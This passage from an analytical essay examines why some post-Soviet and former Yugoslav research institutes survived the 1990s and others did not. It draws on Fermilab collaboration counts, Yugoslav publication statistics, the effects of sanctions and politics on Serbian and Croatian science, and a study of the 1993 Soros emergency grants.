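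From 1968 Khalatnikov also organised Soviet–American symposia so that his theorists could meet Americans. By the 1970s the theorists were publishing in the West and arguing over new results with leading American physicists. The KGB decided who could travel. Migdal made his last such trip in 1976, before he turned down an offer from KGB officers.

When the money ran out, about half of the roughly one hundred scientists took posts abroad, but most kept ties with the institute. By May 1992 it had a joint centre with Israel's Weizmann Institute, largely paid for by Yad Hanadiv, a Rothschild family foundation. Eight physicists had arrived for six months, and similar groups were to follow each year. The Weizmann Institute (1992) reported that Anatoly Larkin, one of the eight, thought the centre unique because it invited whole groups instead of individuals. Khalatnikov compared the move to "moving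 to a new office". Many of the visitors already knew their hosts, and some had former colleagues who had emigrated to Israel.

The institute had 62 researchers in 2019, some of them very old. A sizeable minority worked mainly abroad but spent part of the year at the institute for almost no pay. Kolokolov doubted that the institute could rely on such devotion forever, and he wanted to turn it into an international centre before it dissolved. It still chose its students by Lev Landau's "theoretical minimum", a set of hard exams. Kolokolov said there were young people, but not many. Some staff had come from elsewhere in Russia, including Kolokolov, who had spent 17 years at the Budker Institute.

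The school also continues outside Russia. The Landau theorist Mikhail Feigelman was setting up doctoral training in Ljubljana, with optional co-supervisors in Karlsruhe or Grenoble, according to T-invariant's *I'm looking for freaks who are interested in science* (2024). But when Migdal tried the Landau style of questioning on undergraduates at Princeton, half the class dropped the course.

### Dubna and Protvino

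Two of the five institutes did similar work under the same government and had long dealt with the same foreign laboratories. Soviet science channelled most of its particle physics and foreign collaboration through Dubna after 1956, according to *Highlighting Ukrainian Contributions to the Development of the Field of Particle Physics* (2026). Scientists from Ukraine who studied or worked there, or in Moscow or Leningrad, had more chances to travel than those who stayed at home. Shiltsev lists the Soviet and post-Soviet laboratories that took part in experiments at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory near Chicago, between 1972 and 2017:

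| Laboratory | Fermilab experiments |
|---|---|
| Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, Dubna | 28 |
| Institute for High Energy Physics, Protvino | 17, plus accelerator work |
| Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP), Moscow | 16 |
| Lebedev Physical Institute, Moscow | 11 |
| Petersburg Nuclear Physics Institute | 9, plus accelerator work |
| Moscow State University | 8 |
| Institute for Nuclear Research, Moscow | 4 |
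| Kiev National University; Tashkent Physical Technical Institute | 2 each |
| Kharkov, Tomsk, Yerevan and Kazakh State (one institution each) | 1 each |
| Budker Institute, Novosibirsk | 1, plus accelerator work |

The first five laboratories account for 81 of the 102 entries, and institutions in republics other than Russia account for only seven. This suggests that foreign contacts were concentrated in a few places before anyone needed them to survive. The list is seriously limited as evidence of earlier ties because it runs to 2017, so a laboratory that did well after 1991 could add to its total. However, Shiltsev describes formal links with Fermilab, CERN and other foreign laboratories throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

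Dubna belonged to its member states, so no single government could close it. Former Soviet republics joined after the breakup. Shared membership spread the risk only partly, because most members were formerly communist countries whose own economies were shrinking. Dubna also had machines that foreigners needed. Its heavy-ion laboratory, working with the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, first made element 114 at the end of the 1990s. But Dubna lost its special position, because other Russian laboratories could now deal directly with CERN or Fermilab.

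Protvino came second on the Fermilab list but was close to closing in the mid-1990s. Times Higher Education reported that the institute had lost about 30 top scientists and that its director, Anatoly Ageyev, feared it might have to shut if another 50 left. The usual pay was 80,000 rubles a month, about £13. The institute was trying to put scientists on better-paid contracts but had little money to do so.

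The main project of the institute at Protvino, an accelerator called the UNK, never ran. Workers had dug a 21 km tunnel 60 m underground. Work officially stopped in the 1990s, although construction ended only in 2013, according to Physics World. The Budker Institute could ship a magnet to Geneva, but the UNK was useful only if somebody finished it there at Protvino. Foreign physicists had little reason to pay for that while CERN was preparing the LHC and the United States was building the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas.

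The American machine also showed the risk of relying on partners. In 1993 Protvino, Dubna, ITEP and the Petersburg institute were all due to help build its detectors, according to the American Institute of Physics, but the US Congress cancelled it that October. Protvino outlived both the American machine and the UNK, so it failed only in part. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's national nuclear research centre, has credited work for CERN with preserving Russian expertise through the hard years. That route has closed too, and in 2025 he cited Western sanctions as a further reason to revive the UNK.

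ITEP survived the 1990s but ran into trouble later. In April 2014 its managers dismissed the physicist Alexander Gorsky for "truancy" after he attended a workshop at Stony Brook University in New York. The Moscow Times reported that four physicists left ITEP's academic council, accusing it of failing to defend him. ITEP ranked third on the Fermilab list and had the kind of foreign contact that had kept other institutes going, but by 2014 a physicist could lose his job over such contact.

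### How the five explanations fare

The table sets the advantages of the five institutes side by side. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially for Dubna and Protvino.

| Institute | Needed little equipment | Foreign partners before 1991 | Something to sell | Collection or instrument outsiders valued | Line of teachers and students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budker | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong |
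| Eliava | Partly | No | Little export until 2000 | Yes | Kept up with foreign help |
| Landau | Yes | Yes | No | No | Strong |
| Dubna | No | Yes | Little | Yes | Drew students from several republics |
| Protvino | No | Yes | Some, through CERN | Not the UNK | Unclear |

A low need for equipment explains the Landau Institute's survival well but doesn't explain the Budker Institute's at all. Landau scientists could work anywhere with a blackboard, which also made it easy to leave, and about half did. Their low need for equipment therefore did more to protect their research than to protect the institute.

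Having something to sell helped only when the buyers were outside the collapsing economy. The Boreskov Institute of Catalysis, a neighbour of the Budker Institute, drew 43% of its 1995 budget from contracts with foreign industry, 25% from the state and 6% from Russian industry. Most institutes had no customers abroad, and domestic customers had stopped ordering, so the market gave applied science little help, at least in Russia. Feinberg (1992), in *Soviet Science in Danger*, had thought that fundamental science was in special danger because applied science had its own ways of adapting to a market. Even with a rare product, the Eliava Institute took a long time to find new buyers.

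The Eliava collection is the best case of an asset that outsiders valued. Its worth rose as bacteria became resistant to antibiotics. An accelerator usually loses value as others build better ones. Protvino's existing machine was the most powerful in the world when it opened in 1967, but by 1991 it was far behind its Western rivals. The Budker Institute fits this explanation only if its workshops count as such an asset.

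A strong line of teachers and students is the hardest explanation for survival to test, because every surviving institute credits its own. Skrinsky says that 90% of the Budker Institute's staff had graduated from two local universities where its physicists taught. This must have helped, but the Soviet Union's other physics institutes had eminent teachers too, and ITEP later ran into trouble despite its reputation. A good school seems to matter more for what an institute can still do after ten years than for whether it gets through the first two, when survival depends on money. At the Eliava Institute, the PhageBiotics Foundation began supporting the training of Georgian students only in 1997, after the scientists had kept the work going through the worst years.

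### Partners from before the crisis

Earlier partnerships partly explain why some institutes got foreign support sooner than others. The Landau Institute had a joint centre in Israel within five months of the end of the Soviet Union, because Khalatnikov was dealing with people who already knew his physicists. The Budker Institute had made American contacts in 1966, when its leaders spent a month touring laboratories in the United States. The Eliava Institute had no such partners. Georgiy Eliava had worked in Paris with Félix d'Herelle, a co-discoverer of phages, but the Soviet authorities executed Eliava in 1937 and d'Herelle never returned to Georgia. The institute's researchers first made contact with Western investors after the 1996 article, and by then the production side had been sold for a very low price. Foreign money would probably have helped more in 1992.

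Partnerships could not guarantee an institute's main project, as Protvino found, and the number of partnerships is a poor guide to how an institute fared. The Budker Institute is at the bottom of the Fermilab list with one experiment, but it came through better than Protvino, which had 17. What the partners wanted mattered more. Scientists in a joint experiment mostly contribute their own time and share the results, while a customer that orders magnets has to pay the institute, which can then pay its engineers.

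The same contacts also helped people leave. Shiltsev argues that earlier collaboration gave physicists the reputations and connections they needed to find jobs abroad. Among the 3,343 authors on several large experiments of the 1990s and 2000s, he counts 82 at institutions in the former Soviet Union and 62 emigrants. The field gained whether physicists stayed or left, but the effect on the home institute depended on whether the partner paid for work done there or offered its people jobs. The Landau Institute had both kinds of partner.

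### Theory and experiment

Mathematics and theoretical physics were strong before the collapse and needed little equipment after it. Both also had methods that the West lacked. Pronskikh (2026), in *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream*, argues that Soviet schools, working in isolation, had developed original methods in mathematics, several branches of physics, materials science and parts of chemistry. American institutions hired scientists to get this knowledge, and a university could hire a mathematician without having to move a laboratory.

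Pronskikh's larger point is that the émigrés' knowledge was finite and gave them less of an advantage once they had published it. The argument concerns individual careers, but it suggests why a field that relies on what its members already know may do well for a few years and then struggle unless it trains new ones. The Budker Institute's trade was different because each new accelerator abroad needed new magnets.

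Experimental fields suffered more at home. Letokhov wrote in 1999 that scientific equipment was "dying even faster" than the workforce, and he expected Russia soon to be importing its oscilloscopes. Yet equipment can also hold a group together, because foreigners who want to use it have to visit or place orders with the people who run it. In the mid-1990s scientists at the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory produced a record magnetic field of about 28 million gauss in joint experiments. Software is an exception, because its authors can take it with them. Pronskikh describes a code for simulating radiation, begun at a leading Soviet institute in the 1970s, whose main author took it in the early 1990s to an American laboratory, which built a group around it.

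Theory survived better as a body of knowledge, while the best experimental institutes had a better chance of keeping a working team in one place. Most experimental institutes had no foreign customer and had neither advantage.

### The institutes without histories

All these cases are subject to survivorship bias, because institutes that survived have websites, anniversaries and directors who write memoirs, which institutes that faded mostly lack. Even Protvino, the failure among the five, still exists. Pronskikh warns of the same bias in accounts of emigrants, where the later Nobel Prizes of a few people make individual brilliance look like the reason for everyone's success.

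Survivors' accounts can mislead. Suppose 200 institutes had something to sell and 20 of them thrived. The 20 directors would all credit their products, and hardly anyone would hear from the other 180. Products would seem to explain survival even if institutes without them had done just as well. Russia's industrial research institutes are a real reason for caution, since they existed to serve customers and still shrank far faster than the Academy's.

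Graham reported in Issues in Science and Technology that the most successful Russian institutions drew 25% or more of their budgets from abroad, well above the average for Russian research. Foreign money may have made them successful, or foreign funders may have chosen institutes that were already strong. The Skrinsky plan suggests that both happened. CERN would not have ordered magnets from an institute that could not make them, and the orders then kept the institute able to make more.

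Letokhov gives another reason to think the missing institutes differed from the famous ones. He wrote that many of the institutes the state founded quickly after the Second World War had no scientific tradition, and that secrecy protected them from outside judgement. Some of their losses may have done little harm to science. Other institutes may have had good groups but no eminent director or friend at CERN. A fairer test would start from a full list of the institutes that existed in 1990, record what each had then, and follow all of them, including those nobody has written about.

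## Publication records and case histories from the former Yugoslavia

The six Yugoslav republics had shared a country and much of a research tradition, but after 1991 they experienced very different shocks. Bosnia suffered the most and Slovenia relatively little. Serbia saw little fighting on its own territory before 1998, but from 1992 the United Nations required other states to suspend official scientific cooperation with it. The breakup is therefore close to a natural experiment, in which an event affects some people but not similar others, so researchers can estimate its effect without designing a trial. Counting all the articles from a republic also reduces survivorship bias, because the count includes articles by groups that later fell apart.

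The republics already differed before the war, so some of their later differences would have appeared without it. Slovenia was the most developed, and Nenad Tanović, a Sarajevo physicist, told Tatalović and Jarić Dauenhauer that physics in Bosnia had never been as strong as in Slovenia, Croatia or Serbia.

### Four republics compared

The articles in this table are those in the Science Citation Index, a database of selected journals. The rows on spending and emigration are based on Tatalović and Jarić Dauenhauer.

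| | Slovenia | Croatia | Serbia | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10 days in 1991 | 1991–95 | Kosovo war, 1998–99, with 78 days of NATO bombing | 3 years 8 months, 1992–95 |
| UN ban on official scientific cooperation | No | No | From 1992; formally ended in 1996 | No |
| Articles per 100,000 people, 1990 | 29.6 | 18.4 | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Articles per 100,000 people, 2000 | 76.8 | 26.0 | 11.3 | 0.6 |
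| R&D spending, % of GDP, about 2019 | 2.39 | 0.9 | 0.87 | Under 0.1 |
| Emigration | Low until budget cuts in 2011 | Heavy | Heavy in the 1990s, with some return since | Severe and continuing |

By 2000 Slovenia was publishing about 2.6 times as much per person as in 1990. Serbia was slightly below its 1990 level, and Bosnia's already tiny output had fallen by more than two-thirds.

The Slovenian spending figure probably overstates real research. Companies, mainly two drug makers, supply 77% of the money, and Dragan Mihailović of the Jožef Stefan Institute says that tax breaks encourage firms to class all sorts of activities as research. *Exploring high scientific productivity in international co-authorship of a small developing country* (2023) cites lower figures, 1.5% for Slovenia and 0.5% for Serbia. By either pair of figures, Slovenia spends roughly three times as large a share of its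 economy on research as Serbia does.

Macedonia stayed out of the wars of the 1990s, and its research articles per person roughly doubled during the decade, from a very low base. But it has spent only about 0.2% of GDP on research over the past 20 years. The physics institute at the university in Skopje shrank from about 30 physicists with doctorates to 21 because the government stopped replacing people who retired.

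### Counting the papers

In the late 1980s Serbia published more than 900 indexed articles a year, about twice as many as Slovenia. By 1995 its output was a third lower than in 1991, and Slovenia and Croatia had caught up. Serbia recovered to 1,543 articles in 1998, compared with Slovenia's 1,116, but its output fell 28% by 2000. Bosnia published 50 articles in 1991 and between 18 and 27 a year after the war.

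Igić (2005), in *War and scientific output moving beyond war*, compared two damaged cities, Sarajevo and Novi Sad in northern Serbia, with Ljubljana and Istanbul as controls. He counted articles in English in the same index for every year from 1987 to 2003. A selection of his figures:

| City | 1987 | 1991 | 1995 | 1996 | 1998 | 1999 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarajevo | 25 | 40 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 31 |
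| Novi Sad | 80 | 117 | 113 | 187 | 182 | 134 | 140 |
| Ljubljana | 321 | 444 | 633 | 787 | 902 | 1,159 | 1,584 |
| Istanbul | 133 | 277 | 475 | 808 | 1,000 | 1,159 | 2,188 |

Sarajevo still published 36 articles in 1992, the year the siege began, probably because most of the manuscripts were already with journals. The worst years came later, but publication never stopped altogether, as Igić pointed out in *Amid War, Scientific Publication Survives In Former Yugoslav Republics* (1997). Sarajevo did not return to its 1987 level until 2002.

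Novi Sad's article count fell very little under the sanctions, and its main loss was the growth it missed. If its output had grown as fast as Ljubljana's after 1991, it would have published about 417 articles in 2003 instead of 140. Ljubljana is a demanding comparison, because it was the capital of the richest republic and had far more research money. Istanbul is an even odder one, since Igić himself writes that pressure to publish leads some Turkish scientists to sacrifice quality for quantity.

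All four cities published more in 1996 than in 1995, and Istanbul published 70% more. Research output doesn't grow that fast in a year, so the index probably covered more journals or the search found more articles. Some of Serbia's recovery after the sanctions may therefore be due to how papers were counted, but the gaps between cities are too large for that to explain.

Counts like these also leave out books and most work in local languages, which matters little for physics but a great deal for history or law. They can also understate how much research scientists did. Miša Kopečni, who ran a nuclear institute near Belgrade, told AIM, a network of independent Balkan journalists, that some foreign publishers, including Elsevier, had decided not to publish Yugoslav scientists' papers, whatever their quality (*Unfulfilled Dreams of Milos S*, 1994). If this was common, part of the fall in Serbia's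 publication count to 1995 reflects publishers' refusals rather than a drop in research.

Other errors inflate the count. Petar Grujić, of the Institute of Physics in Belgrade, complained in Europhysics News in early 1999 that institutes counted papers by staff on long leave abroad as research done at home. Some of Serbia's 1,543 articles in 1998 may have come from laboratories in other countries.

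### Who wrote with whom

Co-authorship gives some evidence of contact, unlike a plain count of papers. *Yugoslav politics, "ethnic cleansing" and co-authorship in science* (Lewison and Igić, 1999) measured it among Serbia, Croatia and Slovenia, and between each of them and Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, from 1986 to 1995. The paper used the Salton index, which divides the number of joint papers by the square root of the product of the two countries' totals, so a country that publishes more papers without more joint ones has a lower index. By this measure, Serbia was relatively isolated from 1992 onwards.

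Lewison and Igić also compared researchers' names before and after the war to see whether the ethnic make-up of science had changed. They found no sign of a change in Serbia or Croatia as a whole. They did find some changes in Serbia outside Belgrade, consistent with reports that Croats had been driven out of Vojvodina, the province around Novi Sad. Names are a crude guide to ethnicity, especially in a country with many mixed families, so they could easily have missed a small change.

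The largest study, by Ivanović, Jovanović and Fritsche, covers 223,135 publications from 1970 to 2014. It appeared as *Scientific Cooperation in the Republics of Former Yugoslavia* (2015) and, in a fuller journal version, as *Analysis of scientific productivity and cooperation in the republics of former Yugoslavia* (2016). They searched the Web of Science for 769 names and spellings of towns, because papers from before the breakup gave only Yugoslavia as the country. They then mapped joint papers in four periods: before the wars, during them (1991–99), in the following decade, and from 2010 to 2014.

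Before the wars, Serbia and Croatia published the most and worked together the most. In the 1990s, three-way cooperation among Serbia, Croatia and Slovenia almost disappeared, while Croatia and Slovenia worked together more. Links with Serbia began to return after 2000, and Ivanović and colleagues concluded that they had fully recovered by 2010–14.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The study counted a cooperation whenever a paper had institutions from two republics, without adjusting for growth in the total number of publications, nearly half of which date from 2008 or later. In 2008 Serbia began requiring researchers to publish in Web of Science journals to win promotion, and the database had begun to include several Serbian journals. Large experiments may also have inflated the count. Croatian and Serbian groups both belong to CMS, a large detector at CERN, so a CMS paper counts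 as a Serbian–Croatian collaboration even if the Serbian and Croatian researchers on it have never met. Ivanović and colleagues say their data can't show whether old partners had resumed working together or new ones had replaced them.

### Sanctions, isolation and bombing in Serbia

Serbia suffered shortages, isolation and, in 1999, physical destruction, while its economy was failing and its government was authoritarian. In Resolution 757 of 30 May 1992, the UN Security Council (1992) banned most trade with Serbia and Montenegro and told all states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people or groups sponsored by or representing the Yugoslav state. Private contacts between scientists remained formally legal.

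The trade ban deprived laboratories of spare parts and chemicals. The best-known complaint about it comes from the Yugoslav mission to the UN, an interested party. In *The Effects of the Sanctions on Scientific-Technological Development*, Djokic (1994) reported that about 100 joint projects with the United States had ended and that Yugoslav scientists had lost access to CERN and to computer networks. Djokic also reported that 476 experts had left universities and leading institutes between the end of 1991 and early 1993. But in the same letter, Djokic wrote that no American joint project had received money as of May 1991, a year before Resolution 757. If the date is right, the loss of American projects began before the sanctions.

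Domestic funding was also falling. The University Library in Belgrade used to add 25,000 volumes a year, about two-thirds of them from abroad. In 1993 it got a tenth of what it needed, and a staff member told AIM that both the sanctions and smaller state grants were to blame. *Sanctions and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, written by the public health researcher Richard Garfield for the Humanitarian Practice Network, cites economists who think the sanctions did less harm to the economy as a whole than the secession of four republics, government mismanagement and the 1999 bombing.

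The sanctions are easier to blame for isolation, because foreigners went further than the resolution required. Milan Kurepa, a Belgrade atomic physicist, told Times Higher Education that the post would not carry journals because they weighed more than 100 grams, so scientists had them sent to Hungary and drove there to collect them. Some institutes set up private firms in Hungary to buy supplies. Times Higher Education's *Yugoslavia counts cost of sanctions* (1996) reports that scholars from Belgrade and Graz, in Austria, occasionally met in Bulgaria or Greece. Researchers with friends abroad could get round the ban. Younger researchers had relied on exchange schemes to make such friends. According to Djokic, at least 500 Yugoslav scientists and young experts had been training abroad under agreements between governments.

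Isolation also cut scientists in Serbia and Montenegro off from the kind of foreign help that Russian scientists were getting in the same years. Resolution 757 banned sending money to anyone in either republic, except for food and strictly medical or humanitarian purposes. A foreign foundation that wanted to pay Belgrade physicists to keep working would have had to argue that the payments were humanitarian aid.

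The bombing began in March 1999. Jagoš Purić, the rector of Belgrade University, listed damage to its agriculture faculty and to faculties in Niš and Priština in Jobbins (1999), *Rector's tale of Belgrade bombing*. Purić was a government appointee, but Times Higher Education also reported damage in Belgrade and Niš. It reported that the universities had closed, while Purić said his own was open but admitted that students weren't attending classes.

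The number of Serbian articles fell by 10% in 1999, probably because of something earlier than the bombing, since most papers that appeared that year must have been with journals before it began in March. The larger fall in 2000 fits the bombing better, but it also fits a purge of the universities that had started in 1998.

### Why the damage outlasted the sanctions

The Security Council ended all its sanctions on Yugoslavia on 1 October 1996 (United Nations, *Security Council Decides on Immediate Termination of All Sanctions*, 1996). Scientists in Belgrade noticed little improvement. Grujić wrote two years later that the state was bankrupt and that the science ministry had stopped paying for foreign journals. Governments had renewed only a few of their frozen research contracts with the country.

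Garfield describes a similar failure in the trade in medicines. While the sanctions lasted, a UN committee paid for many medical imports out of frozen Yugoslav funds and gave sellers legal protection. Once the committee withdrew, Yugoslav buyers ran up bad debts, foreign firms lost confidence, and imports of medicines fell. Suppliers of laboratory equipment had the same reasons for caution. States also imposed new sanctions over Kosovo, the last of which ended in January 2001.

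The government of Slobodan Milošević did much of the later damage. Under the University Act of 1998, the state appointed rectors and deans, and staff had to sign new contracts that Grujić called pledges of loyalty. A law professor, Vladimir Vodinelić, refused to sign and lost his post. The electrical engineering faculty suspended twelve teachers. The act also cut Belgrade University's eight research institutes off from the university, and so from its students. Grujić opposed the regime and wrote in anger, but he also criticized his own colleagues, reporting that only five of about 200 employees at the Institute of Physics had signed a petition against the act.

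Some Serbian academics thought the sanctions had helped Milošević. Ivan Ivić, a Belgrade professor, argued in 1996 that they had strengthened the regime by isolating its critics. This is plausible because the critics were often the people with the most Western contacts, but nobody has tested it.

Organised foreign help came late. In May 2000 scientists met in Maribor, Slovenia, on the initiative of the Munich physicist Julius Wess. Kurepa told the meeting that his colleagues had received no books or journals since 1991. The scientists agreed to supply Serbian colleagues with the journal *Nuclear Physics*, which cost $20,000 a year, and German university rectors raised half a million marks, as AIM's *Slovenia and Balkan* (2000) reported. In particle physics, the formal return took until 2003, when Serbia signed its agreement to contribute hardware to ATLAS, another CERN detector, according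 to Jovićević's *IPB* (2024), a talk on the Belgrade group's work.

### Croatian sociology

Politics also reshaped sociology in Croatia, which faced no such sanctions. In *Making and Remaking a Social Science*, Cosovschi (2024) studied the field using more than twenty interviews and a database of over 200 authors who published in the country's main sociology journal between 1986 and 1996.

Before the war, the journal had more authors from Ljubljana and from Belgrade than from any Croatian town except Zagreb. In 1989, more than twenty institutes from all the republics carried out a joint survey of Yugoslav society. One of its leaders was Mladen Lazić, a Serbian sociologist at the Institute for Social Research in Zagreb. Lazić moved to Belgrade just before the fighting started, and coordinating the data work became difficult. The war cut the telephone lines between Croatia and Serbia, and in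 June 1992 the Croatian government banned scientific cooperation with Serbia and Montenegro. Lazić recalled that Croatian colleagues asked to withdraw articles from Serbian journals because they feared punishment.

The new nationalist government also turned on IDIS, which it associated with the communist era. It cut the institute's funding so sharply that the staff fell from 40 in 1989 to 23 in 1994. In 1991 the government founded a rival institute, later named after the nationalist writer Ivo Pilar, which hired some of IDIS's researchers. In 1993 the science ministry refused to fund a study of the end of communism by researchers from IDIS and Zagreb's Faculty of Arts, partly because the study's questions seemed to reflect "the system of socialist values".

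Very little of this shows in the number of papers. The journal's output peaked in 1990 and then dropped sharply, but over the war years it was about the same as in the 1980s. Sociologists who couldn't afford surveys wrote theory instead. The change appears only in who was publishing. Cosovschi scored each institution by how well its authors were connected to other important ones. The Faculty of Arts scored 1 before the war, and IDIS fell from 0.7 to 0.37.

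Poverty explains the missing surveys, but not why a government short of money would underfund one institute and found another in the same field. Cosovschi found his interviewees through personal recommendations, which may have favoured people who resented the new government. However, he checked their accounts against other sources, and the ministry put its refusal in writing.

Sociology also shows that a national total can hide differences between fields. Ivanović and colleagues found more joint work between Croatia and Slovenia in the 1990s, but Cosovschi found that Slovenian authors published much less often in the Croatian sociology journal. Physicists in the two countries kept working together, but less than before, because many excellent researchers had left Zagreb.

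### Losses in Bosnia, returns to Belgrade

Bosnia's losses look close to permanent. The country has no well-functioning science body at state level, because the Dayton Agreement left science policy to its two entities and ten cantons, some of which spend nothing on research. The number of universities grew from four before the agreement to 43 by 2019, 35 of them private, but fewer than 15 students a year graduate in physics. The University of Sarajevo set up a metal-physics laboratory, but physicists who trained there now work in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

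Belgrade's Institute of Physics has done better, with about 40 returnees. In the institute's *How to stop the brain drain?* (2023), its director, Aleksandar Bogojević, says that for ten years more people had been returning than leaving, although departures had also grown. The returnees mention family, home, academic freedom and working conditions as good as those abroad. The institute conducted these interviews itself, and only with people who came back.

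The Institute of Physics Belgrade could offer returning physicists a working group to join, which Sarajevo could not. It had come through the 1990s with about 200 employees, and in 2023 it had more than 200 researchers in 25 laboratories. Serbia is outside the EU, but its scientists can apply for some EU grants. One of these, worth €2.5 million, brought the physicist Emil Božin back from the United States, the institute reports. The institute also had a diaspora of emigrant researchers who kept in touch with one another and with colleagues at home, and some of them had helped the young scientists who stayed behind. Serbia now pays for such contact, and in 2025 its Science Fund approved 45 projects for visits by scientists abroad, according to the institute's *The Institute's Researchers Win Three Projects Within the Diaspora Programme* (2025).

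It is hard to say whether the grants drew researchers back or returning researchers brought in the grants. Jakša Vučičević won a European Research Council grant after returning from France. In Zagreb, the Ruđer Bošković Institute's *From Oxford to Zagreb* (2026) credits returnees with bringing such grants home. Bodrožić, in *The Return of Highly Skilled Migrants to Serbia*, argues that what returnees can contribute depends on conditions in their home country. Those conditions have been uneven in Serbia, where scientists were protesting over late salaries in 2013, as Scientific American's *Scientists in Serbia Protest against Dire Financial Situation* reported.

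The returns are also small compared with the losses. Kopečni's nuclear institute lost an average of 24 young scientists a year in the early 1990s, so in two years it lost more people than the Institute of Physics later regained in ten. Many of the returnees probably belong to a later generation. One of them, Nataša Adžić, came back after nine years abroad. A physicist who left Belgrade at 28 in 1992 would have been 59 by 2023, with a career and often a family elsewhere.

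## Did emergency money work? The Soros grants of 1993

On 9 December 1992, while UN sanctions were stopping foreigners from sending money to scientists in Serbia, the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years for research and science education across the former Soviet Union. This was far more than any government or private programme was then giving. Physics Today reported Soros's claim that the gift equalled 20% of Russia's annual science budget at the exchange rates of the time. Spread over two years, that is about 10% a year.

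Foreign donors often favoured institutes that were already strong, but the first grants from Soros's new International Science Foundation used a much cruder rule. Scientists who just qualified had almost the same record as others who just missed, so the scheme was a natural experiment on the effect of the money itself.

### Five hundred dollars for three papers

Goodman reports in *Noted Researchers Laud Donation To Russian Science* that Soros wanted a body loosely modelled on the US National Science Foundation. It would bypass the senior scientists who had divided up the money in the Soviet system. Peer review takes months, and Soros wanted to pay people at once, so the foundation began with emergency grants, which were small payments to keep researchers working through a crisis.

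Its Russian and American board members settled on a rule that staff could apply without judging anyone's research. Any basic scientist in the former USSR could get $500 by listing three papers published between 1988 and 1993, either in international journals or in one of 102 leading Soviet ones. Applicants also had to sign a statement that they would spend most of 1993 on the research they described, had worked abroad for no more than three months in 1992, and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. The money arrived about four months after the announcement, and nobody checked how the recipients used it.

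A $500 grant was about a year's salary for a scientist, and possibly more. A household survey suggests that the average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month, which would make $500 worth 19 months' pay. Ganguli, who interviewed scientists in several of the former Soviet republics, heard of pay as low as $7 a month. Many recipients remembered spending the grant on basic living costs. One chemist wrote to Soros in August 1993 that it would give "a possibility to survive at least during a year in science".

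The foundation then gave a further $1,000 each to the research teams of the roughly 2,000 strongest applicants. Staff added up the impact factors for each applicant's three papers and picked the highest totals in each field. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent articles. Each winner could share the money among up to four colleagues, at most $300 each, but could not name a boss or a close relative.

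Ganguli reports over 28,000 recipients in the published 2017 version of the study, compared with about 26,000 in the 2011 working paper. By the higher count, the individual and team payments totaled about $16 million, less than a sixth of what Soros had promised. The American Relief Administration had provided similar help during the famine of 1921–23, when it fed Russian scientists, some of whom were starving.

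### Two physicists and one year's difference

Comparing everyone who got a grant with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because scientists needed a good publication record to qualify. Recipients would probably have published more than non-recipients after 1993 even without the $500.

Ganguli's solution was to compare only people close to the eligibility cutoff. Two Moscow physicists of about the same age, with similar specialities, might each have published two articles in 1992. The first also published one in 1988, and the second published one in 1987. The first had three qualifying papers and could get $500 by applying. The second had only two, because the 1987 article was too early to count, and could not. Neither could have known in 1987 that an article's publication year would matter, and a journal's backlog might have determined it. If the first physicist then published more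 than the second after 1993, the grant is the most likely reason.

Ganguli rejected two other ways to define "close to the line". One was to compare scientists who had three papers in the period with those who had two, but these groups differ noticeably, since one paper is a large share of such a short list. The other was to compare scientists whose last paper came out just before the 1993 deadline with those whose last paper came out just after it, but anyone who heard about the rule in time could have hurried an article into print.

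This method is a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in an outcome at the point where a rule starts to apply. Ganguli ordered 2,602 scientists by the year of the earliest of their three most relevant papers, from 1983 to 1991. Those whose year was 1988 or later qualified. Career length and earlier output changed smoothly across the 1988 cutoff, so neither could explain a jump in later output.

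The share of scientists with a grant rose by only about 15 percentage points at the eligibility cutoff, from apparently 11% of those who just missed it to 26% of those who just qualified. Many eligible scientists never applied. Word of the scheme may have spread unevenly, since in a wider group of qualified scientists, those in Russia were 18 points more likely to get a grant than those in republics other than Ukraine. The 11% are probably errors in the data, because the foundation's original applications no longer exist and Ganguli had to reconstruct publication lists from the Web of Science database.

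Because the rule changed whether people got money in only about 15 cases out of 100, the raw difference in output has to be scaled up. Scientists just above the line published about 0.4 more papers each in 1994–97 than the trend below it would predict. Take 100 scientists on each side. The eligible hundred wrote 40 more papers between them, but only 15 more of them had grants. If the grants were the only difference, those 15 people wrote the extra 40 papers:

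0.4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 papers per grant

Ganguli gives 2.6 because she rounds slightly differently. The calculation assumes that qualifying for a grant made no difference to people who never received the money, which seems reasonable because the scheme offered nothing else.

### What the grant changed

The figures in this table come from the 2011 working paper. The baseline is the average for scientists who just missed out on a grant. Ganguli's main estimates also adjust for how long each scientist had been publishing. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

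| Outcome | Baseline | Estimated effect of a grant | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 | 0.3 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | 1.4 |
| Still publishing, 1994–97 | 60% | +8 points | 11 |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | 17 |
| Published from a foreign address after 1993 | 10% | −12 points | 7 |

By 2002, a grant had added 4.8 papers to a baseline of 3.5 and raised the share of scientists still in science by about 40 percentage points, from a baseline of 50%. Ganguli's published article keeps the main conclusions, reporting that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists at the margin, significantly raised the number who stayed in science, and had lasting effects.

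Several checks support the result. When Ganguli tested a false cutoff of four papers instead of the real three, so that everyone near it qualified, there was no jump in grants or later papers. A mock version of the scheme set ten years earlier, when there were no grants, also showed no effect. A separate analysis followed 929 scientists at the real cutoff before and after 1993 and found that eligibility raised yearly publications by about 20%. That figure averages over everyone who qualified, most of whom had no grant. Dividing it by the 15-point difference in the share who received grants gives an effect of a little more than a doubling, though the estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

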